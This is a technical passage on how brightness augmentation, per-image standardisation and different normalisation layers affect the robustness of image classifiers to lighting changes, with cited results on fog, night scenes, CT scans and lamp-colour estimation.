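Training with offsets pushes a network to ignore an offset only if that offset changes its output. In the two-pixel network described earlier, unit B gives zero for the example picture at every offset up to 12 levels. Training on that picture with offsets in this range would therefore change nothing, and the network would still give the wrong label at an offset of 23 levels.

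Augmentation works very well within the range of changes the network was trained on. Benz and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on low-contrast pictures, and it was then about as accurate on them as a ResNet-20 normally is on unchanged pictures. At that contrast, the pictures evidently still contained nearly all the information the network needed.

Training helps less with conditions it did not include. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues trained their segmentation network on both foggy and clear street scenes. Its score in dense fog rose from 0.40 to 0.77, close to its score in clear weather. Its score on night scenes, which it had not trained on, rose from 0.24 to 0.34. That was still a larger gain than divisive normalisation had brought, and the two together reached 0.36. Fog lightens a scene and lowers its contrast, while a night scene is dark with bright street lamps, so training on fog is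 only limited preparation for night.

Augmentation can make a network less robust to changes it did not cover. Benz and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on noisy pictures made networks more robust to noise but less robust to fog and reduced contrast. The settings also need tuning. Cotogni and Cusano chose their random colour changes for CIFAR-10, where training with them more than halved the error under strongly coloured lamps. On ImageNet, a network trained with the same settings made more errors than an ordinary network, even under the coloured lamps. They did not retune the settings because that would have taken too much computing time.

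A learned model can alter training pictures in ways that no simple formula describes. DeepAugment does this with a neural network that turns one picture into another. Schneider and colleagues report an average corruption error of 60.4 for a ResNet-50 trained this way, against 76.7 for the ordinary one. Adding AugMix, which mixes several simple alterations, lowered the error to 53.6. Re-estimating the batch statistics lowered it further to 45.4, so even this varied training had left the network sensitive to mismatched statistics. These scores average over all 15 corruptions and don't isolate brightness. A learned model's range is also limited, since one trained only on daylight pictures is unlikely to produce a realistic night scene.

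If brightness predicts the label, random offsets reduce the network's reliance on it but do not eliminate it. In the example of gulls photographed by day and owls at dusk, each extra grey level raised the log odds of "gull" by 0.0125. Adding random offsets with a standard deviation of 40 levels doubles the variance within each class, which halves that increase to about 0.006. No finite range of offsets would bring it to zero, and very wide ranges would destroy the pictures through clipping.

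### What a network loses by ignoring brightness

A network that is invariant to brightness and contrast cannot use them as cues, even where they are reliable. If two pictures differ only by an offset and a positive gain but belong to different classes, the network gives both the same label and misclassifies at least one. For example, per-image standardisation turns every completely flat picture into the same list of zeros, so a classifier that uses it cannot distinguish a black card from a white one if the card fills the picture.

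The small loss of the offset-equivariant ResNet-50 suggests that few photographs in ImageNet depend on such distinctions. In CT scans, however, the absolute values matter. Suppose two tissues have values of 40 and 60 Hounsfield units in a scan with a mean of −200 and a standard deviation of 400. Per-image standardisation turns them into 0.60 and 0.65. If another scan contains more air and has a mean of −400 and a standard deviation of 450, the tissue at 60 becomes 1.02. The amount of air changes the standardised value far more than the difference between the tissues does. Fixed constants are the better choice here because they preserve the scale. Ordinary MRI scans have no common unit, so standardising each scan discards little that a network could rely on, provided the scans show similar parts of the body.

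Day and night are a less clear case. A network that ignores offset and gain gives the same output for a daytime street scene and a uniformly darkened copy. But real night scenes also differ from daytime ones in ways that no uniform change produces. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues found that night photographs had much higher contrast than daytime ones. Street lamps and lit windows also create patterns that are absent by day, which an invariant network could still use to recognise night. It would have more trouble telling noon from a heavily overcast afternoon.

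Removing brightness again at every layer can discard more than the lighting. Instance normalisation gives each channel the same mean and standard deviation in every picture. A channel that responds to stripes then has the same average output for a zebra as for a horse with a few faint marks, at least until the next ReLU. Benz and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with each kind of normalisation and measured its average accuracy on the corrupted pictures:

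| Normalisation | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Batch, with stored statistics | 74.0% | 40.2% |
| Group | 82.4% | 43.6% |
| Instance | 83.2% | 34.4% |

Instance normalisation was the best of the three with ten classes and the worst with a thousand, possibly because telling apart a thousand classes, many of them similar, depends more on how strongly a feature is present. Benz and colleagues did not test this explanation.

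Some tasks need the information that an invariant classifier discards. Cotogni and Cusano also built an offset-equivariant network that estimates the colour of the lamp in a photograph. Its output has to change with the lamp's colour and be correct even for lamps that were not in its training data. Under strongly coloured lamps, its median error, measured as the angle between the true and estimated colours, was 3.4 degrees, compared with 30.3 for the ordinary version. Under the original lighting, the two were about equally accurate.

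A developer who wants a classifier to use brightness in a controlled way could standardise each picture and pass its original mean and standard deviation to the last layers as two separate inputs. The developer could then change those two numbers while keeping the standardised picture fixed, to measure how much the label depends on brightness and contrast.
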